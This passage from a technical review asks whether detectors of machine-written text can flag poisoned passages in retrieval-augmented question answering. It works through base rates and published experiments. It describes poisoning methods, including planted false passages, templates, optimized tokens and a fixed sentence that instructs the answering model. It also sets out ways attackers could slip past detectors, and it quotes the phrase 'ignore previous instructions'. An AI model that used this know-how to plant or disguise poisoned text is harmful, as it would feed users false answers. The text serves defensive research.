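The table contains two kinds of error that are easy to confuse. A detector false positive is a human-written passage flagged as machine-written, and there are about 6,500 of these. A poisoning false alarm is a clean passage treated as poisoned, and there are about 339,000 of these if the operator treats every flag as a sign of poison. In 98% of these false alarms, the detector correctly identified the passage as machine-written. A perfect detector would eliminate the detector false positives, but it would also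 flag the roughly 17,500 clean machine-written passages that this one missed, so poisoning false alarms would rise to about 350,000.

A vendor's advertised false positive rate of 1% refers to the first kind of error, but the operator's false alarm rate in this example is 34%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how low a false alarm rate has to be when the target is this rare. He considered software that searches computer logs for break-ins at a site where 20 of a million daily records come from an intruder. Even if the software catches all 20, only about two-thirds of its alarms are real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 2% at 1 in 1,000. He expected staff to soon learn to ignore such alarms.

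In the corpus of a million passages, at least half of the flagged passages would be poisoned only if the detector flagged no more than about 95 clean ones. With $t = 0.95$, at most about one clean passage in 10,000 could then be machine-written, even if the detector never flagged human-written text.

A sign that is rare in clean text can be useful evidence of poisoning, even when few documents are poisoned. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which people plant in web pages to redirect language models. The phrases matched 20,350 pages, and checks confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 of them, nearly half. Only about eight in a million addresses had confirmed planted instructions, but innocent matches were almost as rare. Machine authorship is a much weaker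 sign because many ordinary publishers also use machine-written text.

The innocent matches also resemble the correct flags in the table. When Google ran a similar search of the web in 2026, most of the pages it first detected did contain the phrase but were not attacks. Many were research papers and security articles about prompt injection.

### One attacked question

Now suppose an attacker has targeted the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the system retrieves ten passages, five poisoned and five clean. Before any test, the odds that a passage is poisoned are 1 to 1. With the same detector and $a = 0.35$, a flag multiplies those odds by 2.8, which raises the probability that the passage is poisoned from 50% to about 74%.

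The likelihood ratio is the same as in the corpus-wide scan, but the base rate is higher because the attacker built the five passages to match this question and the retriever gathered them into a list of ten. Retrieval raised the odds of poison from about 1 in 10,000 to even, while the detector raised them less than threefold. Schnell gives a similar comparison for essays. If a detector catches 95% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, about 16% of its flags are correct when 1% of the essays are machine-written, and about 95% are correct when half of them are.

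The absence of a flag is more informative here than a flag. If machines write all the poison, the detector misses 5% of it and leaves 66% of clean passages unflagged, so an unflagged passage among the ten has a 7% chance of being poisoned. Dropping every flagged passage would leave, on average, 3.3 clean passages and 0.25 poisoned ones, which would be a good defence. But this result depends entirely on all the poison being machine-written ($w = 1$). If people or simple templates supplied half of it, the same filter would leave 2.6 poisoned passages and the same 3.3 clean ones.

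The base rate for a question also depends on how many passages the operator retrieves. Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question and found that when the system retrieved more than five, nearly all the additional ones were clean. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this as the first step of a defence, retrieving more passages to increase the clean share before filtering. If five of 50 retrieved passages are poisoned, a flag in the illustrative example would raise the probability of poison from 10% to 24%. In Zou and colleagues' default attack, by contrast, 96% of the top five passages were poisoned. At that base rate, even an unflagged passage in the example would have a 64% chance of being poisoned.

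### Why operators rarely know which base rate applies

The figure of 74% applies only to questions under attack, and the operator does not know which questions those are. Zou and colleagues' attack hardly ever affected other questions, so most lists of retrieved passages contain no poison. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages per question, one question in 1,000 is a target, and five of that question's ten passages are poisoned. Out of 10,000 retrieved passages, the detector flags nearly all of the five poisoned ones and about 3,400 clean ones, so a flagged passage has a 0.14% chance of being poisoned. The chance is higher if many users ask the target question, but the operator does not know whether they do.

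A wrong answer gives some reason to suspect an attack, but systems also make mistakes without one. Zou and colleagues' system answered 30% of the target questions from Natural Questions incorrectly before any attack. A complaint that the system named Tim Cook as the CEO of OpenAI would be stronger evidence, because such a specific and surprising error is harder to explain as an ordinary failure.

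The base rate can also depend on the subject of the question. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that almost a fifth of chatbot responses to questions about Russia's invasion of Ukraine cited sources attributed to the Russian state. Such sources are not necessarily poisoned, and the figure is a share of responses, not passages. Still, the finding suggests that an average over all subjects could badly understate the risk on a contested one.

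Experiments can use a higher base rate of poisoning than an operator would find. *RAGuard* (2026), for instance, evaluates a defence with poison ratios from 5% to 30%. At 30%, the illustrative flag would correctly indicate poison 55% of the time, compared with 0.03% in the corpus of a million documents. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, therefore does not carry over from an experiment to a real corpus, although the likelihood ratio can if the clean text, the attack and the detector are similar.

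### Does the detector work equally well on poison?

The formula uses the same $t$ for poisoned and clean machine-written passages. Schum and Martin warn against making a similar assumption about witnesses, whose chance of reporting an event may depend on whether the defendant is guilty. The assumption is doubtful here too, because poisoned passages are often short and attackers can choose wording that detectors handle badly.

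Suppose the detector still catches 95% of clean machine-written passages but only half of the poisoned ones. With $w = 1$ and $a = 0.35$, the likelihood ratio falls from 2.8 to 1.5. If it catches 30% of the poisoned ones, the ratio is 0.9, and a flag is slight evidence against poisoning even though a machine wrote every poisoned passage. An operator who takes $t$ from a detector's published accuracy on essays and news articles could therefore treat a flag as evidence of poisoning when it is evidence against it.

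### Does the machine-written share of poison stay the same?

The value of $w$ depends on which attack the attacker chooses. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes two versions of its attack. In one, a language model writes the false passage. The other needs no model to write the passage, because it fills a fixed template with the question, the true answer and the false one. Zou and colleagues tested a fixed sentence that instructs the answering model to give the false answer. It succeeded on 62% of the targets from Natural Questions and 93% of those from HotpotQA.

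Passages with optimized tokens may be machine-made in the ordinary sense, but an authorship detector is likely to classify them as human-written because their perplexity is far higher than that of clean text. *MIRAGE* (2025) also found this difference in perplexity.

If a language model writes half of the poison and the detector treats the rest as human, the likelihood ratio at $a = 0.35$ is 1.4. If the model writes only a fifth, the ratio is 0.6. The assumption that a language model writes all of the poison ($w = 1$) fits many published experiments fairly well, but a defender who relies on it gives attackers a reason to produce some of their poison another way.

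### Are the passages independent?

Expected counts, such as the 95 poisoned passages flagged in the corpus of a million, hold even if the detector's results on different passages are correlated. But they are averages, and a single attack could turn out very differently. If one attacker produced all 100 passages with the same model and prompt, the detector might catch nearly all of them or hardly any. Planted instructions do cluster in practice. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the ones they confirmed.

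Independence matters more when an operator combines flags. Suppose the detector flags all five passages retrieved for a question, and the operator compares the possibility that all five are poisoned with the possibility that all five are clean. If the flags are treated as independent, the likelihood ratio is 2.8 to the fifth power, or about 173. But suppose that the clean passages would all come from one website, and that 35% of websites write everything with a model while the rest never use one. The likelihood ratio for five flags is then only 2.9, barely above the 2.8 for one flag, because the first flag already provides most of the information about whether the site uses a model.

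People easily count redundant evidence twice. In Schum and Martin's experiments, participants tended to do this with redundant testimony when they judged a body of evidence as a whole. The error disappeared when they assessed its details one at a time.

### Does the web-wide share apply to retrieved passages?

The value of $a$ should be the machine-written share of the clean passages that compete with the poison, which may differ from the web-wide average. In a collection of official documents it could be close to 1%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 49 with the illustrative detector. For recent commercial pages it could be well above a third. Retrieval can change the share further, since some retrievers rank machine-written text above human text with the same meaning.

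In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Pangram classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. If the detector flags 16% of clean retrieved passages, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 6.3, compared with 10 at the 10% rate found across the web. The audit does not show how much of the difference between the two rates comes from retrieval and how much from the topics or the age of the pages.

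Instead of borrowing either number, an operator can run the detector on the passages their own system retrieves for a large sample of ordinary questions. As long as attackers have targeted few of those questions, the share of passages flagged is a good estimate of the formula's denominator. The numerator is harder to estimate because it requires a sample of real poisoned passages.

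## Experiments that ran detectors on poisoned collections

Real poisoned passages are hard to obtain, so researchers make their own, add them to a collection of ordinary text and measure how many a detector finds. The results vary widely. One type of trained classifier was almost perfect in some tests and no better than chance in others, and much of the difference seems to come from how the experimenters assembled the poisoned and clean texts.

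### An early test on Wikipedia passages

In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Pan, Pan and colleagues (2023) measured how much damage false text from a language model can do to a question-answering system, and tried a detector as one of three defences. They used GPT-3.5 to write the false text and planted it in two collections. One held 21 million Wikipedia passages from December 2018, which they paired with 1,500 questions from Natural Questions. The other held 3.3 million passages of news from 2020, paired with 1,534 questions about COVID-19. They planted one false document per question, so the planted passages made up about 0.02% of the Wikipedia collection at most, and about 0.1% of the news.

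One question asks how effective a COVID-19 vaccine had to be, at minimum, to satisfy Anthony Fauci's hopes in June 2020. The correct answer was 70% and the false one was 50%. Pan and colleagues produced their documents in four ways:

1. They gave GPT-3.5 only the question and asked for a background document. Any falsehood was the model's own mistake, so this method simulates contamination without an attacker.
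2. They gave it the question and the false answer, and asked for a document supporting that answer. PoisonedRAG makes the persuasive half of its passages in much the same way.
3. They gave it a genuine human-written passage and told it to "modify as few details as possible" so that the passage supported the false answer. In the Fauci example, the result is a news report on Johnson & Johnson's vaccine trials in which a success rate of 98% has become 50%.
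4. They asked it to restate the false answer in ten different ways, which produces a repetitive list that looks nothing like an article.

The repetitive lists lowered accuracy the most. In the worst case, a system's accuracy on Wikipedia questions fell from 28% to under 4%. The lightly revised passages reduced the number of correct answers by 14% to 32%, depending on the system and the collection.

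Pan and colleagues built their detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa to separate model-written passages from human-written ones. They trained it on 80% of the 15,000 passages that the system retrieved for the Wikipedia questions, ten per question, and tested it on the other 20%. They trained a second version on an existing dataset of real Wikipedia snippets and GPT-3's continuations of Wikipedia text. They chose this dataset because it resembled the planted passages in genre, topic and length.

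| How GPT-3.5 made the planted text | AUROC after training on the same kind of text | AUROC after training on the ready-made set |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a document around the false answer | 0.997 | 0.648 |
| Lightly revised a human-written passage | 0.914 | 0.507 |
| Restated the false answer ten times | 0.998 | 0.526 |

They reported no detector results for the news collection, or for the documents that GPT-3.5 wrote without a false answer to support.

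The lightly revised passages were the hardest to detect, whichever training set the detector had. Pan and colleagues don't explain why, but their instruction to GPT-3.5 may be the reason. If the model followed it, it changed only a percentage and perhaps added a sentence, so a person wrote nearly all the words in the finished passage. That leaves little machine-written text to detect, though the changed percentage is all an attacker needs. The experimenters also cut the 1,500 revised documents into about 2,300 passages of 100 words, so a few passages labelled "machine-written" may be entirely human text.

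The drop from 0.998 to 0.526 between the two columns is harder to explain, because a change of model seems unlikely to account for it by itself. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are closely related, and the ready-made set came from the same encyclopedia as the clean passages. Pan and colleagues are right, though, that a defender does not know which model an attacker will use and so cannot count on having matching examples.

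The format of the passages may have helped the first detector. The 1,500 documents that GPT-3.5 wrote around a false answer became only about 1,700 passages, so most fitted into a single passage with a proper beginning and end. A 100-word passage from the middle of a Wikipedia article usually starts and stops mid-sentence. A classifier could separate the two very well by checking whether the text is complete, without learning anything about how machines write. This would not help a detector trained on other data, where human and machine texts may both be complete or both be cut. Such failures are common in trained classifiers, but the published scores can't show whether one happened here. A test that trimmed every passage in the same way would settle it.

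An operator scanning a corpus has no labelled sample of the next attacker's work, so the right-hand column better shows how this detector would have performed in use. It is a poor guide to current detectors, because RoBERTa trained on one small collection is very different from a commercial product such as Pangram. The difficulty with lightly revised text is more likely to have persisted, because it comes from the text itself.

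### The same detector on PoisonedRAG texts

In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) ran a RoBERTa detector, which they credit to Pan and colleagues, against PoisonedRAG. It was one of five baselines for their own method, which uses the answering model's internal activations to decide whether an answer resulted from poisoning. They used Llama 3 8B as the answering model and three standard question sets.

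| Question set | RoBERTa: true positive rate | RoBERTa: false positive rate | RevPRAG: true positive rate | RevPRAG: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97.7% | 6.3% | 98.6% | 0.9% |
| HotpotQA | 95.6% | 1.8% | 97.3% | 1.7% |
| MS MARCO | 94.6% | 7.0% | 97.8% | 1.1% |

On HotpotQA, the two methods perform almost equally well. Because Pan and colleagues built their classifier to recognize machine-written text, a reader could take these figures as strong evidence that machine authorship can identify poisoned documents.

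The RoBERTa baseline in *RevPRAG* may have done well without detecting machine-written text. Tan and colleagues describe it as a discriminator that separates accurate documents from ones that contradict the facts, whereas Pan and colleagues trained theirs to separate model-written from human-written text. Tan and colleagues do not explain in the main text how they trained their version. If they used PoisonedRAG passages as one class and ordinary passages as the other, the classifier could have learned to recognize machine authorship, false claims or neither. A classifier that looked only for PoisonedRAG's conspicuous opening (the copied question or the optimized tokens) would also do very well.

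Tan and colleagues also calculate these rates for answers rather than passages. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned answers that a method catches, and the false positive rate is the share of correct answers that it wrongly attributes to poisoning. RoBERTa classifies text, and each answer has five retrieved passages, so some rule has to combine verdicts on passages into a verdict on the answer. How the rates for answers relate to rates for passages depends on that rule. For example, if one flagged passage were enough to flag an answer, and mistakes were independent, a false positive rate of 6.3% for answers would correspond to only about 1.3% for passages.

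The test set was also made up of clear-cut cases. To train RevPRAG, Tan and colleagues collected cases in which the system either retrieved accurate text and answered correctly or retrieved poisoned text and gave the attacker's answer. A deployed system also makes ordinary mistakes, and an operator needs to know how often a detector flags those as attacks.

Even if the reported rates are accurate, only about 1.5% of flagged answers for Natural Questions and about 5% for HotpotQA would be poisoned when one answer in 1,000 comes from poisoning.

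### Tests based on perplexity

A perplexity score needs no training examples, so it cannot depend on whether those examples match the attack. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried one on a different kind of retrieval system. GraphRAG uses a language model to read the corpus in advance and extract a network of entities and relations, such as "Stuxnet uses DLL Injection" (Stuxnet is malware, and DLL injection is a technique for running hostile code). The system then answers questions by following links in the network. Liang and colleagues planted text that replaced one relation with a false one. A single false relation can corrupt the answers to every question that depends on it, such as how to detect Stuxnet and how to mitigate it.

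One experiment tested whether perplexity could identify the planted text, since a language model had written it. The AUROC was 0.53, about the same as guessing, when GPT-4o wrote the passages, and 0.68 when a Llama model did. To catch 80% of the Llama passages, the filter also had to flag 60% of the clean text, a likelihood ratio of only 1.3.

The apparent failure of authorship detection in this test is hard to interpret because Liang and colleagues do not identify the model that produced their perplexity scores. Like Zou and colleagues, they attribute the scores to cl100k_base, which is a tokenizer and cannot produce them. Their own table of settings lists it as the token encoder, next to a separate language model. If the scores came from a weak or unsuitable model, they could be uninformative for that reason alone.

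Liang and colleagues also expected model-written text to have higher perplexity than human text, while authorship detectors rely on the opposite pattern. The difference hardly matters for the GPT-4o passages, since reversing the test would only change the score from 0.53 to 0.47. It matters much more for the Llama passages. If they counted high perplexity as the sign of poison, the score of 0.68 means the planted text tended to be more surprising than the clean text. A detector that flags predictable text would then have scored 0.32 and flagged clean passages more often than poisoned ones.

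Machine-written poison could have unusually high perplexity here because the attack's prompt supplies sentence patterns that announce a sudden change in the facts as of a particular date, sometimes with the names of entities in capitals. One example is "the most populous city in UNITED STATES is LOS ANGELES". Few ordinary texts contain such a sentence, whether written by people or machines. As in the capybara problem, the subject matter raises the perplexity of a machine-written text.

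Some of the clean text was also unusually predictable. Liang and colleagues built their medical collection by inserting names from a database into fixed sentences, so line after line states that a disease "presents the symptom" of something. They made the cyber-security collection in a similar way. Neither a person nor a language model composed these lines in the usual sense, and a language model would easily predict the repeated pattern. Liang and colleagues do not specify how much of this text went into the perplexity test, but comparing strange poisoned text with template sentences would reveal little about how machine prose differs from human prose.

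In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang and colleagues present RAGOrigin, a method that traces wrong answers to the passages behind them. They cite five works on detecting machine-written text, including DetectGPT, but only to contrast ways of choosing a cutoff. Those detectors use cutoffs from labelled data, while RAGOrigin sorts the candidate passages for each wrong answer into two clusters and treats the higher-scoring cluster as poison. Zhang and colleagues do not include any of the five detectors as baselines.

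They did test a perplexity filter, but one that flags text for being too surprising. They scored 1,000 random clean passages with Llama 3.1 8B and set the cutoff at the highest perplexity among them. The filter missed every black-box PoisonedRAG passage on all five question sets, as one would expect with fluent text. An authorship test would instead flag text with low perplexity, so the published miss rates don't show how well one would have worked.

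The cutoff was unreliable against the other attacks. On HotpotQA, the filter caught every passage from Phantom and AgentPoison, two attacks that optimize their wording against the retriever. On Natural Questions, it missed every passage from these two and from the seven other attacks. A cutoff equal to the highest value in a sample of clean passages depends on a single passage, so one table of figures or garbled page could raise it above the values of nearly all other passages.

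In the same comparison, the perplexity filter caught none of the poisoned texts from black-box PoisonedRAG, yet its accuracy was 57% on Natural Questions and 77% on HotpotQA. Those percentages match the share of clean texts among the candidates, so a filter that never flagged anything would have scored the same.

### What human readers noticed

To test how well people detect machine-written text, Pan and colleagues gave three college students 50 of the documents that GPT-3.5 had written around a false answer, mixed with the 50 most closely related Wikipedia passages. The students identified the source correctly 57% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. All three improved in the second half, so the researchers suspect that people new to the task would score below 57%. The RoBERTa detector made almost no errors on the same kind of text, but it had been trained on 12,000 labelled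 passages.

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) reports a much larger difference. In a study of 600 documents, readers flagged 56.7% of PoisonedRAG texts and 7.3% of benign ones. Agreement between readers was fairly good, at 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two rates give a likelihood ratio of about 7.8, so a reader's flag is stronger evidence of poisoning than a correct flag for machine authorship would be in a corpus with much clean machine-written text.

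However, the readers were judging whether a document looked suspicious, and machine-written prose need not look suspicious. Qian describes PoisonedRAG's output as high-perplexity text and gives a figure above 150 for attacks of its type, compared with an average of 28 for clean passages. Such text reads badly, which suggests that Qian's version contained optimized tokens or some other visible disruption, and the readers may simply have noticed the bad writing. The black-box passages that passed Zhang and colleagues' filter did not have this defect.

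A second, smaller study by Qian supports this reading. Reviewers thought that 12% of the token strings made by Zhong and colleagues' method would probably survive an editorial check, compared with 78% of the passages from Qian's attack, SilentRetrieval. That attack starts with the genuine passage that ranks highest for the question. It changes a few words at a time to keep the passage close to the question, rejects versions that become too surprising, and has Llama 2 add a sentence containing the false claim. The resulting passages have an average perplexity of 32, slightly above that of clean text.

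In the study of 600 documents, readers flagged SilentRetrieval's passages somewhat more often than benign ones, but the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.064). The passages are also difficult for a detector of machine-written text because a person wrote much of the wording and their perplexity is slightly above normal rather than below it.

### Why "poisoned" and "machine-written" coincide

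The clean passages in most of these experiments come from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Pan and colleagues used Wikipedia from 2018 and news from 2020. Tan, Zhang and Qian each used question sets from the second half of the 2010s, such as Natural Questions and MS MARCO. Researchers like these collections because they are large and familiar and come with known answers. But hardly any of their text can have come from a modern language model, while a model wrote all or part of the typical poisoned passage.

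These experiments compare poisoned passages written by machines with clean passages written by people. They include no clean machine-written passages and usually no poisoned human-written ones, so whether a passage is machine-written almost always matches whether it is poisoned. A classifier can therefore score well at finding poisoned passages just by recognizing machine-written text.

Three hypothetical detectors have each learned something different from the same training data. The table shows their ideal behaviour on the two groups that the benchmarks leave out.

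| What the detector has learned to recognize | Clean passage by a machine | Poisoned passage by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Machine authorship | Flags it | Passes it |
| False claims | Passes it | Flags it |
| The format of one attack, such as a copied question at the start | Passes it | Flags it only if it has that format |

All three detectors can score perfectly on the two groups that the benchmarks do include. Tan and colleagues and Pan and colleagues disagree about what the RoBERTa detector measures, and this is hard to resolve from its results because both sets of rates fit either description.

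The practical consequences would differ a great deal. Take the HotpotQA rates from *RevPRAG*, treat them for simplicity as rates for passages, and suppose that the detector responds to machine authorship. It then flags 95.6% of machine-written passages and 1.8% of human-written ones. In a corpus where machines wrote 35% of the clean passages, it would flag

$$0.35 \times 0.956 + 0.65 \times 0.018 \approx 0.346$$

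or about 35% of them, nearly twenty times the published rate. The likelihood ratio would fall from 53 to 2.8. With the Natural Questions rates, it would fall from about 16 to 2.6. If the detector responds to PoisonedRAG's format instead, clean machine-written passages would mostly pass and the low false positive rate would survive, but an attacker could get past the detector by changing the format.

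Tan and colleagues ran one test in which a language model altered the clean text. GPT-4o added spelling and grammar mistakes to half of the clean passages, affecting about a tenth of the words in each. RevPRAG's false positive rate with Llama 3 8B stayed between 1.1% and 1.8%. But mistakes make a text look less like typical machine writing, so they would probably make the clean passages easier for the authorship detector to tell from the poisoned ones. Tan and colleagues did not rerun the RoBERTa baseline on the altered passages.

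### A control that would separate the two

The missing control is a set of clean passages by the same model that wrote the poison. For the question about Fauci, an experimenter could give GPT-3.5 the same prompt twice, once with the false answer of 50% and once with the true answer of 70%. The two documents would have the same author, purpose, style and approximate length, and would differ mainly in whether the central claim is correct. For PoisonedRAG, the experimenter could also copy the question in front of both versions, so that a detector could not identify the poison by its format. The experimenter would then add both versions to the corpus, where the retriever could return them alongside the old human-written passages.

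Pan and colleagues could have generated a matching clean document for each of their 1,500 Wikipedia questions for between $15 and $60. They estimated that a false document of 200 words cost between one and four cents to produce, and a true one would have cost the same. Someone would still have to check the clean documents, because a model can add errors of its own to an article whose central claim is right.

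They already had part of such a control. In the first of their four methods, they gave GPT-3.5 only the question and had it write documents meant to answer correctly. On Wikipedia questions, these documents reduced the number of correct answers by at most 6%, far less than the deliberate falsehoods did, which suggests that many of the documents were accurate. Running the detector separately on the accurate and inaccurate ones would have shown how it treats harmless machine-written text.

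Poisoned passages written or edited by people would fill the other gap, although they cost more to produce. An experimenter could hire writers to make the same false claims or to change a single fact in a genuine passage. The hand-edited passages would also be useful to compare with the lightly revised ones, since the same fact could be planted in both so that they differ only in who edited them.

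When the corpus contains all four groups, the experimenter should report how often the detector flags each one, because a pooled false positive rate depends on how many clean machine-written passages the corpus includes. The most informative comparison is between true and false passages by the same model. If a detector that scored 0.99 on the usual benchmark had an AUROC near 0.5 on this comparison, it could not tell poison from harmless machine-written text.

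## Simulations of collections that fill with machine-written text

Poisoning experiments mostly leave out clean machine-written passages, but a separate line of research focuses almost entirely on them. These studies simulate what happens to a retrieval system when people publish large amounts of model-written text for ordinary reasons and that text enters the system's collection. Most of the simulations involve no deception, so they can show how an authorship filter affects machine-written text that nobody planted.

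### Ten rounds of added text

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Text May Harm Your Retrieval!*, put a detector into such a system and followed it for ten rounds. They began with the same 21 million human-written Wikipedia passages that Pan and colleagues had used, and took 200 questions from each of four question sets: Natural Questions, WebQuestions, TriviaQA and PopQA. Each round had three steps:

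1. The system retrieved 100 passages per question with BM25, a method that scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, and reordered them with a neural model.
2. The detector removed the passages it judged machine-written. The best five of the rest went to three answering models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o mini).
3. Each of the three models wrote a new passage of about 100 words for the question, and these passages joined the collection.

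The models wrote in four ways, chosen at random. They wrote from the question alone, wrote from the question and the retrieved passages, rewrote one retrieved passage, or rewrote one to suit the question better. Huang and colleagues then deleted giveaway phrases such as "As an AI language model".

One question is who Ben has a baby with in the British soap opera *EastEnders*. The answer is Lola Pearce, but none of the four sample passages names her. One says Ben has a son called Lex, and another speculates about a different character's pregnancy. These are ordinary model errors that nobody introduced deliberately.

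Each round added 2,400 passages, so by round 10 machine-written text made up about 0.1% of the collection. Yet without a filter, people had written only 16.3% of the top 20 results. The collection held up to 27 machine-written passages per question, generated with the question or its search results as input, and these pushed other passages out of the top 20. The machine-written share of a whole collection may therefore be a poor guide to the share in its search results.

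### What the filter saved and what it cost

Huang and colleagues mainly used the detector by Guo and colleagues that takes both the question and the text as input. They tried three versions. The first was the published detector, unchanged. They fine-tuned the second on 30,000 human passages and 30,000 that Llama wrote from the question alone. For the third, they added a round of machine-written text to the Wikipedia collection. Llama then wrote new passages in all four ways, using what the system retrieved from this mixture, and they trained the detector on those passages.

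The table gives exact match, the percentage of replies that contain the correct answer, averaged over the four question sets.

| Filter | Exact match, round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Human share of top 20, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | 62.3 | 60.4 | 16.3% |
| Off the shelf | 62.4 | 60.6 | 59.5 | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 64.1 | 62.6 | 61.1 | 73.7% |
| Retrained on mixed text | 64.2 | 63.8 | 63.4 | 96.7% |

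In round 1 the collection held only human text, so every removal by the filter was a mistake. The off-the-shelf detector removed about 7% of the retrieved passages, and exact match fell by two points. If the mistakes were random, about 30% of questions would lose at least one of their five best passages. The fine-tuned version removed only about 0.2% of passages.

The off-the-shelf detector never made up for this. In round 10 it more than tripled the human-written share of the results, but the answers were still slightly worse than with no filter, so restoring human text to the results evidently does not ensure better answers.

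The retrained detector recovered three of the four points that the unfiltered system had lost. Huang and colleagues give no margins of error, and with 800 questions a gap of one point could be chance, but the improvement appears in all four question sets. The test favours the detector, because its training text came from the same four prompts as the text it had to detect, and from one of the same three models. It also did well on text from the other two models, but that text came from the same prompts.

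The simulation by Huang and colleagues has no attacker who picks a false answer, plants a passage to support it or tries to get past the detector. The filter is meant to remove every machine-written passage, whether right or wrong, so the 96.7% measures how well it separates machine-written text from human-written text. Poisoned passages do more damage than accidental errors, so removing them could bring a larger gain, but an attacker could also write in a way that the training data did not cover.

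Even among these unplanted passages, machine authorship was a poor predictor of harm. Huang and colleagues ran ten rounds without a filter, letting the models write in only one way throughout. Exact match fell by 9.4% of its starting value when the models wrote passages from the question alone, and by 3.6% when they simply rewrote a retrieved passage. The rewrites presumably did less damage because they kept more of the facts in their sources. Huang and colleagues suggest that future systems check the flagged passages for accuracy and show the correct ones to users as optional references.

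### Why detection decays

The fine-tuned detector got worse from round to round, but only on some kinds of text. In every reported round, it caught at least 99.8% of the passages written from the question alone. Its catch rate fell from 98.9% to 86.0% on passages written from the question and retrieved text, and from 99.3% to about 90% on both kinds of rewrite.

The output of the method that writes from the question alone stays the same as the collection changes. The other three methods use whatever the system retrieves, which is human prose at first and later a mix of human prose, model prose and model rewrites of both. Huang and colleagues measured how predictable the retrieved passages were, using their average log-likelihood under a small model, OPT-1.3B. In round 2, machine-written passages were clearly more predictable than human ones, but the gap narrowed in later rounds. A second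 scoring model gave the same result. The gap narrowed through ordinary reuse of text, without anyone paraphrasing to evade detection.

The settings for another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, show how far its signal can weaken. Human passages scored −0.55 on average. Passages that Llama wrote from the question alone averaged 1.74, but those written in all four ways from the mixed collection averaged 0.76. If the scores follow normal curves, as Huang and colleagues assume when they set the cutoff, the AUROC drops from about 0.94 to 0.80, and the filter would wrongly remove nearly a quarter of human passages. That is hard to reconcile with the exact match of 63.0 they report for this filter in round 10, so normal curves may fit the scores badly.

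Text from a mixed collection makes better training data, but more mixing did not improve it further. When Huang and colleagues trained the detector on a third round of synthetic text, its recall on human passages fell from 99.7% to 93.8%. It discarded about 6% of human text, almost as much as the off-the-shelf version, and caught at most half a percentage point more machine-written text. Exact match in round 10 was 61.7, compared with 63.4 after second-round training. Third-round text looks so much like human writing that a detector trained to flag it will also flag some human writing.

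The human share of the top 20 also fell, to 84.4%, which does not fit this account, because a detector with those catch rates should have left it at around 97%.

Second-round training worked best in this simulation, which Huang and colleagues could establish because they knew who had written every passage. An operator who gathers a collection from the web has no such labels and does not know how many times the text has already passed through a model.

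### Pages that were more accurate than the originals

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, compared useful machine-written pages with deliberately false ones. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each through Google's search service. GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, then wrote two further sets of 20 pages per question:

- For the search-optimized set, it combined several of the original pages into one article and worked in their distinctive keywords, as a content farm might.
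- For the adversarial set, it wrote an engaging draft without any sources and then replaced names and numbers with plausible false ones.

A larger model, GPT-5 mini, checked every page against the reference answer. It judged 66.8% of the search-optimized pages correct, 51.7% of the original web pages and 38.4% of the adversarial ones.

Yu and colleagues added one synthetic page per question in each of 20 rounds, until two-thirds of the pages were synthetic. They ranked the pages with either BM25 or a language model and passed the top ten to a model that answered the question.

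| Pages added | Ranking method | Synthetic share of top ten | Synthetic share of citations | Answer accuracy, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-optimized | BM25 | 81% | 87% | 68.2% to 67.7% |
| Search-optimized | Language model | 80% | 82% | 68.4% to 70.2% |
| Adversarial | BM25 | 19% | 0.5% | 68.2% to 65.6% |
| Adversarial | Language model | 0.1% | 0% | 68.4% to 67.9% |

Yu and colleagues tested no authorship filter, but we can work out the effect of a perfect one from their figures. For each question, the 20 search-optimized pages included about 13.4 correct ones and the ten originals about 5.2. The filter would have discarded 72% of the correct pages but only 58% of the incorrect ones. The system would have been left with only the original pages, as it was at the start, so answer accuracy would have risen by half a point with BM25 and fallen by almost two points with the language-model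 ranking.

The same filter would have helped against the adversarial pages alone, since those were wrong more often than the originals. But a detector cannot tell the two synthetic sets apart by author, because the same model wrote both. In a collection with equal numbers of pages from each synthetic set, 52.6% of the machine-written pages would be correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals, so knowing that a machine wrote a page would be almost no help in judging whether it was correct.

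There are two reasons to be cautious about the 15-point lead of the search-optimized pages. These pages drew their facts from the originals, so filtering them out would have removed little information from the system. The "original" pages also came from a live web search, and some may already have been machine-written. Yu and colleagues worry about diversity. When most of the evidence consists of rewrites of the same few pages, accuracy can stay high even though the system has lost its independent sources. An authorship filter might be worth having for that reason, even if it did nothing about false answers.

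The adversarial pages are also a poor substitute for poisoned documents, because more than a third remained correct and they did not push the system towards one chosen answer as PoisonedRAG does. The 2.6-point drop in accuracy with BM25 is barely larger than the noise. With the language-model ranking, accuracy varied by 2.4 points across rounds (66.6% to 69.0%), even though adversarial pages almost never reached the top ten.

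Yu and colleagues propose "perplexity filters" that would flag fluent text with few attributions before it enters the index. They did not test these either, and their search-optimized pages might well be among the first pages the filters would catch.

### Do retrievers prefer machine-written text?

Search-optimized synthetic pages made up two-thirds of the pool and four-fifths of the results. They had the advantage of keywords taken from pages that already ranked well on Google. Adversarial pages written by the same model also made up two-thirds of the pool, but BM25 gave them only 19% of the places, which counts against the idea that the ranking method favours machine-written text.

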